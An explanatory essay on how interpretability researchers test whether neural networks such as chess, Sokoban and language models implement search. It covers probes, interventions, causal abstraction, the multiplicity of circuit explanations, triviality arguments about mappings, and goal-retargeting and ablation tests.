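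A wrong answer doesn't rule out search either. Leela sometimes represents a forced mate but plays a safe move, so someone who looked only at the move would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't represented the mate.

Behaviour is more informative when researchers choose inputs for which particular algorithms would produce different outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend mapping edge cases, patterns of failure and other signatures of specific algorithms. They think the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, since biologists and psychologists use behaviour to decide which mechanisms to look for. The change of rules in the counter game is one such test, and the extra thinking time given to the Sokoban network is another, which ruled out a plain table but not heuristics. These tests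 can rule out only the rival algorithms that someone has thought of.

### Information that the network never uses

A probe can find the kind of information that the strong functional account requires, but it doesn't show whether the network's choice depends on that information. As an extreme example, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model, with a value of −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes, but a probe could read gender from it perfectly.

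Another problem is that a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. The best continuation in chess follows from the position on the board, so a probe that could play chess could work out the third move from the input, before the network had computed anything. The chess and Sokoban studies therefore used small probes and compared them with probes on untrained networks or on the bare board. There is no agreed rule for how small a probe should be. A small probe can also miss information stored in a form it can't read, so its failure is weak evidence against either account.

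### What an intervention leaves open

Interventions test whether the choice depends on the information, which makes them the best evidence for the strong functional account. But they test it only in the cases that researchers try. A program for the counter game might search when the pile is small and use the remainder rule when it is large. Corrupting its evaluation of a pile of four would change its move at seven, and someone might conclude that the program searches, even though it uses the remainder rule for a pile of a thousand.

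An intervention that has no effect is also easy to misread. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who deleted the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Looking for the smallest set of units that produces the correct output doesn't help, since each unit is enough by itself. But forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both are connected to it.

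The type of intervention can determine the conclusion. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

Negative claims are also harder to establish than positive ones. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism*, one example is enough to show that some small circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts, can produce a behaviour, but showing that no smaller circuit can do so requires ruling out every smaller one. A network with 100 parts has 166,750 circuits of three parts or fewer. There is a similar imbalance in testing the structural account. Finding a search inside a network would confirm the account for that network, but a long investigation that found none might have missed it.

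### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding use of interventions. Researchers write down an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

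Here is a simplified version of their network. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 0 or 1, and its hidden units are

$$u_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \qquad u_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

with $u_3$ and $u_4$ doing the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The output is $|u_1 + u_2 - u_3 - u_4|$, where 0 means "alike" and 1 means "not alike". Now match the algorithm's first verdict to $u_1$ and $u_2$ together: both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. To check this, copy those two units from one run into another:

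| Run | Inputs | $u_1, u_2$ | $u_3, u_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, not alike |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, not alike |
| Base with $u_1, u_2$ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, alike |

Changing the base run's first verdict from "match" to "mismatch" in the algorithm gives two mismatches, so the algorithm's answer also changes to "alike". The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source to check for each verdict. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these combinations in which the network and the algorithm agree.

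This method suits the weak structural account. If the algorithm were a search, with variables for the alternatives and their scores, a good match would be evidence that the network had those parts. But trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they couldn't match the verdicts to separate groups of units. They succeeded only after rotating the activations, describing them by new axes that each mix several units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is, which the strong structural account also requires.

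### One network, many algorithms

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

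The network was small enough that every circuit in it could be tested. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and on average each one's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched them produced 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

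Larger networks made the problem worse. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the analysis started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

Not all of these results threaten the structural account. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but if both places contained a search, the network would still contain a search. The account is threatened when different algorithms fit the same network, because a search and a set of heuristics might then both pass the test. Méloux and colleagues showed that the test can fail in this way by comparing algorithms for logic gates. They didn't compare searches with heuristics, so they didn't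 show that it fails this way for chess or Sokoban.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds alternative circuits, but reports that they are not functionally interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

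### When the mapping does the work

The rotation in the trained network is a mild change of description, but more elaborate changes can make almost any algorithm fit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair of inputs matches but never uses the result. It gets its answer in one step from all four inputs, as a lookup table would. Let $d_1$ be the unused result (1 for "match") and $d_2$ the answer (1 for "alike"). The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but an observer can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when $d_1 = d_2$.

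In the table's base input, the first pair matches and the pairs are not alike, so $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$. The second pair's verdict is correctly reconstructed as "mismatch". If an intervention changes the first verdict to "mismatch" and keeps the second, then under this description $d_1$ has to become 0 and $d_2$ has to become 1 to stay consistent. The intervention has therefore written the new answer into the circuit, so the output agrees with the step-by-step algorithm even though the circuit never compares two verdicts.

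Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. They consider any reversible map $\phi$ that redescribes a layer's activations $h$. A swap takes place in the new description, and the result is then translated back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

If $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer retains all the information in the input, that every possible output can be produced by some set of activations in each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

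The experiments went further than the theorem by finding matches in networks that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable represented the order in which the names appeared. When the map was a large enough neural network, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The map had evidently supplied the ability that the models lacked. Maps limited to rotations and reflections came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained and could do the task. A perfect map may also be hard to find in practice. For one of the algorithms tested on the matching-pairs task, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with the complex maps.

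### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers encountered this problem long before. An early theory held that an object implements a computation if some mapping takes the object's successive states to those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues trace the best-known objections to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), who argued that this makes implementation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. If we label the first "seven counters left" and the next "take three", the theory implies that the rock is playing the counter game.

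David Chalmers replied that the definition should be stricter. Each component of a computation's state must correspond to a part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because nothing about it would have led to "take two" if there had been six counters.

Causal abstraction has much the same requirements as Chalmers's account, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that they aren't enough if the mapping is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues call this result an even stronger triviality argument. It is narrower in one way, because it covers only networks that already perform the task and so doesn't apply to rocks.

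That limit is a problem for the structural account. If any map is allowed and the theorem's other assumptions hold, a chess network that plays the same moves as a searching program also implements the search. "Implements a search" then means little more than "behaves like a searcher", which is the weak functional account. Anyone who wants to claim more has to say which maps are allowed.

### Limits on the mapping

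The most common restriction is to linear maps, which include rotations. Later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly, so a linear map is more likely to describe something the network uses. But networks don't always store information this way. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can encode a symbol's position by the size of an activation pattern rather than its direction.

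*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Return to the neuron that encodes gender but has no outgoing connections. Call its value $g$, and let $n$ be the activation that decides between "is" and "are", with negative values producing "is". A linear map can describe the pair by

$$z = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt2} \qquad w = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt2}$$

Suppose the base sentence begins "The man next to the counter", with $g = -1$ and $n = -0.5$. The source begins "The woman next to the counter", with $g = 1$ and $n = -0.5$. Copying $z$ from the source while keeping $w$ from the base gives a new $n$ of

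$$n_{\text{base}} + \frac{g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}}}{2} + \frac{n_{\text{source}} - n_{\text{base}}}{2} = -0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5$$

The model now writes "are" because the map has linked a direction that the model never uses to one that it does, not because the subject's gender controls the verb. The paper reports finding such features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

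Experiments that train a map until the swaps succeed are the most exposed to this. The tree network's scrubbing test is less exposed because it swapped whole attention-head outputs without a trained map. For the swap of "spider" for "ant", the researchers estimated the directions beforehand from ordinary text and did not tune them to change the answer.

Another remedy is to require that the match hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with a different set. Generalization is also central to Geiger and colleagues' position. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any map at all matches the two, but they don't think every such match explains something. They think a good explanation should predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, and they cite a study in which linear maps helped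 to do this, for example when prices were in Turkish lira. It is hard to decide how new an input has to be, since the complex maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation that fits would solve the problem, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and would choose between divisions by their usefulness for a given purpose. That works well for descriptions at different levels of detail, such as a cell and its molecules, but is less satisfying when two descriptions make opposite predictions about whether a network will adapt to a new rule.

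### Swapping the goal

The accounts make different predictions about some interventions. John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* proposes replacing a system's goal while leaving its search process running. If the strong structural account is right about a network, the network should then pursue the new goal about as competently as the old one. The weak structural account allows the goal to be entangled with the rest of the network. The strong functional account makes no prediction, because it doesn't require the goal to be anywhere in particular.

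Critics of the proposal doubt that a search would survive the change. A system with limited computation might compare only ten plans, in which case most of its skill lies in coming up with those ten. The standard algorithm A*, for example, extends whichever route has the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 10, the search starts at 5, and the exit is at 10. After two steps each way, the route to square 7 scores $2 + 3 = 5$ and the route to square 3 scores $2 + 7 = 9$. If someone moves the exit to 0 but doesn't update the estimates, the search still extends the route to 7 first, even though that route now leads away from the exit.

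Wentworth answers that a general search would generate its own estimates, such as straight-line distances in a maze. He also expects a good search to call itself on subproblems, so an engineer would replace only the outermost goal and let the search keep setting its own subgoals. One critic finds such a design plausible but asks why training would leave the goal replaceable. If a fixed goal did no harm, the critic argues, gradient descent might have built one in, along with shortcuts that suit it. The critic also expects retargeting to fail on a human brain, even one that someone could read and edit. Wentworth thinks it would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person, and he points to the variety of jobs that one employee can take on.

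A failed swap doesn't rule out search, as the example of Stockfish showed. A swap can also succeed without search. If Barnett's lander stored the colour it steers towards, changing red to blue would send it to a blue pad while it still followed three thruster rules. A better test would use a new goal that the old rules handle badly, such as a pad behind a ridge. The tree network works easily with a new goal, but its training included goals all over the tree, so this is only modest evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of goals.

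### Removing a part

Another test, so far only proposed, is to remove a suspected search process and give the network different kinds of tasks. If one separable part does the searching, removing it should make the network worse at path-finding, chess problems and planning rhymes, but not at recalling capitals and birthdays. The functional account doesn't predict this, since different parts could play the role of search on different tasks. The weak structural account doesn't predict it either, since it allows the parts of a search to share neurons with unrelated computations.

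Existing evidence on language models gives little reason to expect a clean result, since Gemma2 9B relies on largely different attention heads for rhymes and for articles. Anthropic found that a model without certain shared representations could still converse but lost more complex abilities, which is closer to the predicted pattern. But those representations might not include anything that compares options.

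The test would also need controls. Suppose that removing a part lowers accuracy on path-finding from 90 to 30 per cent and on recall from 90 to 88. Path-finding may just be more fragile, in which case removing random parts of the same size would produce a similar gap. Finding another part whose removal damages recall but spares path-finding would help rule this out. If removing a part has no effect, the network may have a second route to the same result, like the system with two copies of its input.

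### What each test supports

The studies seldom use the terms of the two accounts, so the whole last column below is the author's inference, as are other entries marked with an asterisk.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | Account it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on many new problems | The network has a method that generalizes | Whether good heuristics would do as well | Weak functional |
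| Better answers with more thinking time | Further computation is useful, so the network isn't a plain table | Whether the time goes on comparing options or on spreading information | Weak functional |
| A small probe reads a future step | The information is present | Whether the network uses it | Strong functional, in part |
| Swapping that information changes the choice as predicted | The choice depends on it in the cases tested | Whether the network compares alternatives, and what it does elsewhere | Strong functional |
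| Swaps match a search algorithm under a restricted map, including on new inputs | The network has states that act like the algorithm's variables | Whether another algorithm fits as well, and where the variables are | Weak structural |
| The network drops a bad option that researchers planted | Something in the network evaluates options* | Whether it responds to consequences or has a general bias* | Strong functional and weak structural |
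| The network competently pursues a new goal after a change to the old one alone | The goal is separate from the process that uses it | Whether that process is a search or a set of rules that accept a target* | Strong structural |
| Removing one part damages search on many tasks and spares recall | The tasks share a part that recall doesn't need* | Whether that part searches, and whether the harder tasks were just more fragile* | Strong structural |
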